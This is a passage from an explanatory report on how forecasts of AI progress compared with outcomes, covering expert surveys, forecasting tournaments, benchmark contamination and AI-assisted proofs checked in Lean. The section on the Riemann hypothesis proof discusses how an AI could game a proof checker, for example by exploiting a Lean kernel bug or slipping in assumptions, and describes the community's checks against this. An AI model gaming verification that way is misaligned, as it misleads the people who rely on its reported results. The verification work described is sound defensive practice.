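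| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | GPT-4 could do it in March 2023 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek beat the top human score on the 2024 paper in 2025 |

Each estimate came from only a few dozen people (24 for StarCraft), so the exact years mean little. In a 2023 post on their blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper judged the 2016 forecasts reasonably good overall, though games and robotics had advanced more slowly than the researchers expected, and language and programming faster. The researchers were hardly pessimistic, since they gave 20 of the 32 tasks an even chance of being achieved within ten years.

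The same organisation, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in mid-2022, and Cotra and Piper found that this time the forecasts did worse. The researchers still expected to wait years for a system that could write a good school essay, or answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert with internet access. In Cotra and Piper's judgement, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months. This is a more telling mistake than the ones from 2016, because GPT-3 had been available for two years and the forecasters had much less far to look. (Specialist forecasters in tournaments also expected too little of language models in this period.)

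Others admitted their surprise afterwards. Bengio told a US Senate hearing in 2023, "I and many others have been surprised by the giant leap". Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years, said the progress had caught him completely off guard. His recollection is stronger evidence than most because he was admitting that a view he had held for decades looked wrong.

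The next survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The equivalent date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey.

The estimates themselves deserve little trust, because they varied with how the question was asked. Researchers asked for the year matching a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities in fixed years put it 34 years away. When the question was about all occupations instead of all tasks, which should mean nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. The shift toward earlier dates is more believable, because even the 34-year estimate was shorter than the previous survey's combined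 estimate of 37 years.

Forecasts for single tasks moved much less, by an average of one year, and for 11 of the 32 repeated tasks they moved later. Researchers still expected slow progress in mathematics, giving AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years.

### The story of unfair neglect

Deep learning researchers tell a story in which the rest of the field ignored them for decades and then had to admit they were right. The 2017 reprint of the Toronto paper opens with a version of it. A leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues because the reviewers thought a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The Toronto researchers call their own result the trigger for an "overdue" change.

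In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that constant retelling of this story has given the community an us-versus-them mentality. They suspect that many researchers now see hype as an acceptable way to convince the world. They also mention an argument that the neglect was fair, because it was the prudent response to the evidence in the 1980s and 1990s.

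The Toronto researchers partly agree with that argument. They write that neural networks in the 1980s "did not live up to the very high expectations" of their advocates, and that deep networks needed far more labelled data and computing power than anyone had then. A funder who preferred other methods in 1995 was therefore probably being sensible. The claim that neural networks were unfairly neglected is stronger for the years just before 2012. Rejecting a paper because its method gives no insight, whatever its results, is a poor way to find out what works. In 2006, the organisers of the main machine learning conference also kept a workshop on deep learning off the official programme. Still, reviewers turn down good papers in every field, and the account of the rejection of LeCun's paper comes from people on his side of the argument.

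The error rates of 2012 and the forecasts in the surveys don't depend on whether deep learning researchers were neglected, fairly or unfairly. The surprises can therefore be real even if the story of that neglect is promotional.

Kapoor and Narayanan's objection is stronger against the conclusions people draw from the story. They accept that deep learning researchers have proved sceptics wrong before, but they object that these researchers tend to dismiss evidence that AI is bad at predicting who will commit a crime or do well in a job as one more mistake by outsiders. Success with images, Go and text is weak evidence that AI can make such predictions. A photograph of a dog already contains what a program needs to recognise the dog, but much of what determines whether someone commits a crime or does well in a job happens after the prediction is made.

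## How close did numerical forecasts of AI progress come?

The surveys of AI researchers asked mainly for the year in which a task had an even chance of becoming feasible. Forecasting tournaments and expert panels ask for forecasts that are easier to check, such as the probability that an event will happen by a certain date or the range in which a test score will fall. Since 2021, these forecasters have usually underestimated AI systems' benchmark scores, by a very wide margin in mathematics. They have often overestimated things that benchmarks don't measure, such as how much the public would worry about AI.

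### Scoring a probability

In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, domain experts had given this result a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate probability forecasts in past tournaments. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent of a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015.

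The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. On this question the superforecasters score (1 − 0.023)², or 0.955, and the experts score (1 − 0.086)², or 0.835. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero if that probability was 1, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The superforecasters' log score is ln 0.023, or −3.77, and the experts' is ln 0.086, or −2.45.

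| Forecast | Brier score, gold | Brier score, no gold | Log score, gold | Log score, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.955 | 0.001 | −3.77 | −0.02 |
| 8.6% (domain experts) | 0.835 | 0.007 | −2.45 | −0.09 |
| 50% (a pure guess) | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If somebody believes that an event has probability q but reports p, their expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecast of 0.1 percent for the olympiad result would have had a Brier score of 0.998, barely worse than the superforecasters' score, and a log score of −6.91. On questions with a numerical answer, forecasters spread their probability over the possible values, and the log score depends on how much of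 it they put close to the true value.

Events with a 2.3 percent chance happen about one time in 43, so the superforecasters may have judged the evidence available in 2022 well and been unlucky. The experts gave the result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which on a single question is only modest evidence that the experts understood AI better.

### Benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023

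Early results were respectable. From December 2018 to December 2019, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, ran a tournament on AI with the AI Index, a project that collects statistics about the field. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives the average Brier score at that point as 0.146. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent earns 0.25. Many of the 100 questions were still open, and Metaculus itself supplied the figure.

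In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate forecasts. The prize money came to about $20 per person per question, which may have been too little to motivate much effort.

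| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | School mathematics contest problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many academic subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising pictures that somebody has altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

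The MATH and MMLU results were above the range that the forecasters had thought 90 percent likely. On MATH, they expected AI systems to gain about 6 percentage points in under a year, but the systems gained 43. Progress was slower than predicted only on the altered pictures, a test of robustness, and that result was within the forecasters' range.

The MATH result depended on timing. Google published the top score, from its Minerva model, on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. The previous best was about 7 percent, so if Google had published a day later, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But they also underestimated progress over the following year. In 2021 they had expected a best score of 21 percent by mid-2023, and the actual best was 69.6 percent.

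Better-paid forecasters were also too cautious. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The group had given about a 75 percent chance that the 2026 score would be lower than the one actually reached in June 2022.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered personal forecasts for June 2023, and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The results fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so both were close to what Steinhardt expected. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters badly underestimated progress on MMLU again. Their middle estimate in July 2022 was 72.5 percent, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2 percent.

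Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and his own forecasts roughly equal at the top, followed by the AI experts from the 2022 tournament, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. He was judging his own forecasts alongside the others, and the ranking covers only two benchmarks. The tournament had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he had to judge its participants partly by comparing their forecasts with a newer one from Metaculus.

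The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes from the two rounds that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The evidence that researchers improved is thin, because the evidence for their supposed errors in the first year came from informal hallway conversations. Steinhardt suspects that they did better in the second year partly because their forecasts were formal and had a little money at stake, and partly because experts who volunteer a forecast are more likely to be right.

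Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed a larger set of questions. It had commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Here too, forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks, but they had expected too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out over the whole set. Some of the overestimates have little to do with AI, since one measure of computing power was a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

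Metaculus's numerical forecasts of AI progress were not very good. On the site's version of the log score, higher is better, and a forecaster who treats every answer in the allowed range as equally likely gets zero. Forecasts on the AI questions averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions with numerical answers, and on about 30 percent of the AI questions they did no better than chance. Scores were not worse on questions that took longer to resolve.

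### Superforecasters and domain experts in 2022

The olympiad forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analysed them. For four outcomes in AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to what then happened:

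| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the 2025 olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. How badly the superforecasters erred is harder to judge, because improvements in language models raised all four results together. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If a single cause drove them all, the chance could be as high as 1 in 43, the figure for the least likely outcome. The superforecasters' four errors in the table probably all came from expecting language models in general to improve more slowly than they did.

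Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50, and domain experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI experts' better scores may therefore reflect optimism about their own field as well as knowledge of it.

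Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Combining forecasts mattered more than who made them, since the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, and even the median forecast did not beat the second. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well for such questions, but it would have been very inaccurate for scores on the MATH benchmark.

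The institute also found almost no link between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about catastrophes by 2100. The tournament therefore offers little support to people who fear AI or to those who do not.

### Enthusiasts' forecasts for 2025

People who expected fast progress made much better forecasts of benchmarks, though over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about what AI would achieve by the end of the year. Most had heard of the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. The research group Epoch AI analysed the answers with the survey's makers and found that half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such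 as human extinction.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (a human expert's solution scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
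| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known result was 66.3 percent. That figure was later corrected to 72.6 percent, which makes the forecast nearly 13 points too low. On Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

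Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. They gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50 percent each time. Because OpenAI rates its own models, respondents were partly predicting the company's judgement.

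The largest error was in the revenue forecast. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the amount they would take in over a year at their current rate) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. This explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure, but it grew nearly fivefold.

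Forecasters overestimated public concern about AI. The median forecast was that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. People who think about AI every day may overestimate how much others think about it.

The survey's respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and few people were more confident of rapid progress. Their benchmark forecasts were still slightly too low overall, so a more typical group would probably have forecast even lower scores, but nobody asked such a group the same questions. Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later.

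### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and mathematics

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) tries to avoid relying on whoever volunteers by targeting people whom policymakers might consult, such as highly cited computer scientists, economists and staff at the leading AI companies. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported the first three monthly surveys of its 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it.

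One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of doing so by 2040, though a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 percent and another quarter put it below 30 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the median forecast for 2030 was about 20 percent among both experts and superforecasters.

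In September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of fluids, although formal validation could take several years. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, compares this with a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, whose median estimate for such a result was about 2054. He also points out that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in a forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

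The LEAP panel counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication, so the earliest possible date is late 2028. Todd estimated a 7 percent chance by December 2027 and calls that estimate "woefully off", but if LEAP applies its rules, the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no and Todd will get an excellent score. Some of the low forecasts for 2030 may also reflect the rules more than doubts about AI.

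Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps to run LEAP, had noticed the two-year rule and gave only 2 percent for 2027, but 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. Mayland was influenced most by a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. Hassabis had an obvious interest in saying so, and Mayland had to decide whether to believe him, but was surprised that the other forecasters had not given the remark more weight. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, Hassabis was right to within a few months about when AI would solve one, although the solution came from OpenAI.

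The panel's forecasts for FrontierMath were also far too low. The median expert expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. According to Todd, the best score had reached 94 percent by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32 percent for the end of that year. A year earlier, AI Digest respondents had correctly expected a score higher than 32 percent.

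### The dispute over the scenario question

LEAP also asked experts about AI as a whole, describing scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow progress, which LEAP's team first reported as the chances experts gave those scenarios of happening.

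The blogger titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the two questions have different answers. Suppose an expert sees a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and expects 90 percent of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent if it does not. The average share of "rapid" votes will then be 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. This is the best answer if the organisers score people by their squared error, as LEAP does. If they used the absolute error, the best answer would be 20 percent, the more likely of the two outcomes. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

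LEAP's team corrected the wording of its report but defended asking about votes, arguing that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" without an agreed way to decide whether it happened. The team also argued that the error did not affect the main findings. titotal accepts that the other findings stand but would also ask experts for their own probabilities.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, made a different objection, which the correction does not address. Even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress, such as AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. People who expected much less had no scenario that matched their view, and the label "slow" may have led others to raise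 their estimates. Connacher Murphy of LEAP replied that "slow" also covered any slower progress, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that scenario.

Without a second version of the question, nobody can tell how much the scenarios influenced the answers, but wording can have a large effect. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the same institute in which people put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 5 percent when they answered in percentages. When they answered in odds, with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The 23 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what experts believed, and LEAP's forecasts of test scores and dates deserve more trust.

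### Forecasts of time horizons in 2026

Some of the most recent forecasts concern the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures it mainly on software tasks. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked what the longest time horizon at 80 percent success would be by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

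Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast for the year and was close to the other two, with over seven months left.

By then the superforecasters were no longer the cautious group. Their median forecast was that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with an 80 percent success rate by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Over the previous nine months they had also raised their estimates of AI's importance to society by about twice as much as the experts had. The superforecasters' caution in 2022 may therefore be a poor guide to how well they will forecast AI in future.

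Ajeya Cotra withdrew a forecast even faster. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the time horizon at 50 percent success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and thought it unlikely to pass 40. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra forecast a higher figure because progress might have sped up. In February, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra withdrew the forecast on 5 March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

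Measurements are very uncertain for tasks this long. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its test had few long tasks. Only 19 took people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of those at least some of the time, including four reliably. Cotra, who now works at METR, doubted that her colleagues could create enough long tasks to measure the best models at the end of the year. It may therefore never be possible to score the revised guess properly.

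In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, August 2026), Cotra graded ten other predictions from January. They gave AI about an 80 percent chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20 percent chance for each of five harder ones. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about five of the ten. It had clearly managed two by mid-August. A model had finished a Pokémon game in roughly the time a ten-year-old might need, and several systems had earned full marks at the 2026 olympiad. Cotra thought AI could probably also make a simple story-based computer game, and counted publishable mathematics as achieved "in spirit". AI had not yet planned a wedding, which was another of the ten tasks.

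Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. Ten tasks are too few to support such an exact figure, and Cotra had two AI models help with the grading. The tasks were also easy to describe precisely, which Cotra says makes them easier for AI.

### Company leaders and everyone else

Todd compares several groups' forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

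Todd isn't a neutral judge. In a March 2025 article, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by 2030. Critics said the article repeated company leaders' hype, so a finding that those leaders were nearly right also vindicates Todd. But Todd admits to several bad forecasts, and all of Todd's clear misses underestimated the pace of progress. Todd had seen progress speed up after 2024 but often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones. Cotra's January forecast also gave the speed-up only a little weight. The speed-up lasted, but this caution is usually sensible because many sudden accelerations don't.

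Forecasters underestimated revenue again. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In most other respects, events moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

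AI experts have not always underestimated the pace of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* called the researchers' 2016 forecasts "just right" overall, a verdict similar to Cotra and Piper's.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, judges company leaders more harshly than Todd does. By September 2026, it had settled five of the 11 predictions it tracks, and only the one about the mathematical olympiad had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions is a very small sample, and the site chooses the most prominent ones, which are probably bolder than what the same people usually say.

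The two verdicts also differ in how they treat lateness. If a company leader promises something in six months and it takes 18, the website records a miss, while Todd counts the promise as a little too optimistic. The delay is only a year, but the work still took three times as long as the leader said, and a five-year promise that slipped by the same factor would be ten years late.

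## Were the surprises real gains in ability?

Most of the forecasts that AI exceeded were of test scores, and a score can rise for reasons other than ability. A model may have seen the test questions during training, or the test may measure something narrower than its name suggests. People may also remember the scores that surprised them and forget the ones that disappointed them, which would make progress look faster than it was. All three have happened to some extent. The best evidence that the gains were real comes from mathematical problems that nobody had solved before 2026.

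### A test that models had already seen

For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of how well AI could program. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes it as 500 tasks taken from problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code and has to write a fix, which the benchmark then tests.

Because the projects are open-source, the human programmers' repairs are on the internet, where AI companies collect text to train their models. A model that has read a repair may be able to reproduce it without being able to work it out. Researchers call a benchmark with this problem contaminated. OpenAI released the Verified version in August 2024, but in February 2026 it recommended that developers stop relying on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons.

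The other reason was that many of the benchmark's tests were faulty, which makes scores too low. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so OpenAI audited 27.6 percent of the tasks, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working repairs. That is about 82, or 16 percent, of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If those tests rejected every repair except the original, a perfect programmer who had never seen the original repairs would score about 84 percent.

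A score of 81 percent could therefore mean that a model was nearly perfect, or that it was much weaker and remembered some of the answers. The AI Digest respondents who expected 88 percent by the end of 2025 forecast too high, but their error is more forgivable because the faulty tests may have left little room for a better model to score higher.

### What a gold medal measured

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems every year, so contamination is much less of a worry. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved the same five problems, just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result was still poor evidence of new ability, because each of that year's problems was either too easy or too hard to reveal any.

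The argument is based on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. Chen rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and the unsolved one at 50, a level he calls "brutal". But in May a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest, and Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 olympiad. None of the six problems was rated between about 30 and 45, the range where an improvement would have shown up. The olympiad usually has two hard problems, and with a second one the models might well have missed the gold medal.

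The medal also reflects what is hard for people, which is not always hard for AI. People find the first problem of 2025 easy once they notice something about the sides of a triangle. The models solved it with paragraphs of algebra, apparently because they lack spatial intuition. Epoch AI still credits them with a gain in reliability, because they had one attempt at each problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

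This argument is convincing about what changed in July 2025, but it does little to justify the superforecasters' view in 2022 that a gold medal was very unlikely. If models were already close to that level in the spring, the progress these forecasters failed to predict had happened a few months before the contest. Any luck in the choice of problems mattered for a year at most, because several systems earned full marks in 2026.

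### Which surprises people remember

A history that runs from ImageNet to AlphaGo to GPT-4 is made up of events chosen because they were surprising, so it would contain surprises even if experts were right on average. Suppose experts forecast dates for 100 tasks, and AI manages 15 tasks years earlier than forecast, 15 tasks years later, and the rest about on time. The early successes make news when a program wins a match or a company launches a product. The delays get little attention because nobody reports that a robot still can't fold laundry. Ten years later, people can name most of the early tasks and hardly any of the late ones, and they conclude that experts always expect too little.

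For example, robots could not do laundry by the date predicted in the 2016 survey of researchers, but this miss is much less famous than AI writing good school essays earlier than predicted.

Judging forecasts from a complete list fixed in advance avoids the problem of selective memory. Researchers did reasonably well on the full 2016 list, which suggests that selective memory explains much of the story that AI astonished everyone in the 2010s. It explains much less after 2021, because forecasts of benchmark scores were still usually too low even though the organisers of forecasting tournaments and panels chose their questions before anyone knew the answers.

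### Problems that nobody had solved

An unsolved problem has no published solution for a model to memorise. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. OpenAI then released 377 results on 6 October, most of which the model had produced from a single prompt.

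On 20 November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved a further result: the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in a finite time even when no outside force acts on the fluid. With Matei Coiculescu they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) considers the Euler proof readable by people but thinks the Navier–Stokes proof needs more work.

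Selection can still mislead here, because a company may try many problems and announce only its successes. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems before the October release. It therefore made progress on roughly one in eleven. That is an extraordinary result for problems that mathematicians had left open. A sceptic could fairly suspect that AI was solving the ones that happened to suit it, though this is much harder to argue for the Riemann hypothesis.

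### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) into another. It is easy to show that the function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. More than 160 years ago, Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other zero has a real part of exactly one half. If he was right, the frequency of prime numbers always stays close to what is expected. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis.

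On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that he found it with an unreleased version of the company's model Claude. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. Alpöge published no paper, only about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

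Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the announcement in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge describes setting out to combine two ideas that worked together in a much simpler case, and finding the right setting for trying this on the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from one of OpenAI's results of 6 October to 16 November, less than six weeks.

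Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this proof, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and an AI system can do together. OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what AI can do with little help.

A proof in Lean can still deceive people. Its author might change a definition so that an easy theorem carries a famous name, slip in an unproved assumption, or exploit a bug in the proof checker. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). By 21 November, the volunteers who maintain Lean's shared library, Mathlib, had answered all four. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities,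 2026) gives the results.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | Yes. It is Mathlib's own version, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Two independent programs found an exact match with Mathlib's version |
| Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? | Very unlikely. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, and two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one |

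The formal statement matters most, because a checker cannot verify that a formula means what people think it means. Here, others wrote the statement long before there was a proof it could have been tailored to. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes it as part of a project on the zeta function and related functions.

Some people reasonably worried that an AI system might exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof, instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that people found several in the kernel that year. Breitner, who wrote one of the two checkers with a correctness proof, has not seen a system try this unless somebody asked it to.

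Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files on the day of the announcement. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and another did so in just over three. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks separately. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of only about 76,000 lines on 25 November. That version passed every check the next day.

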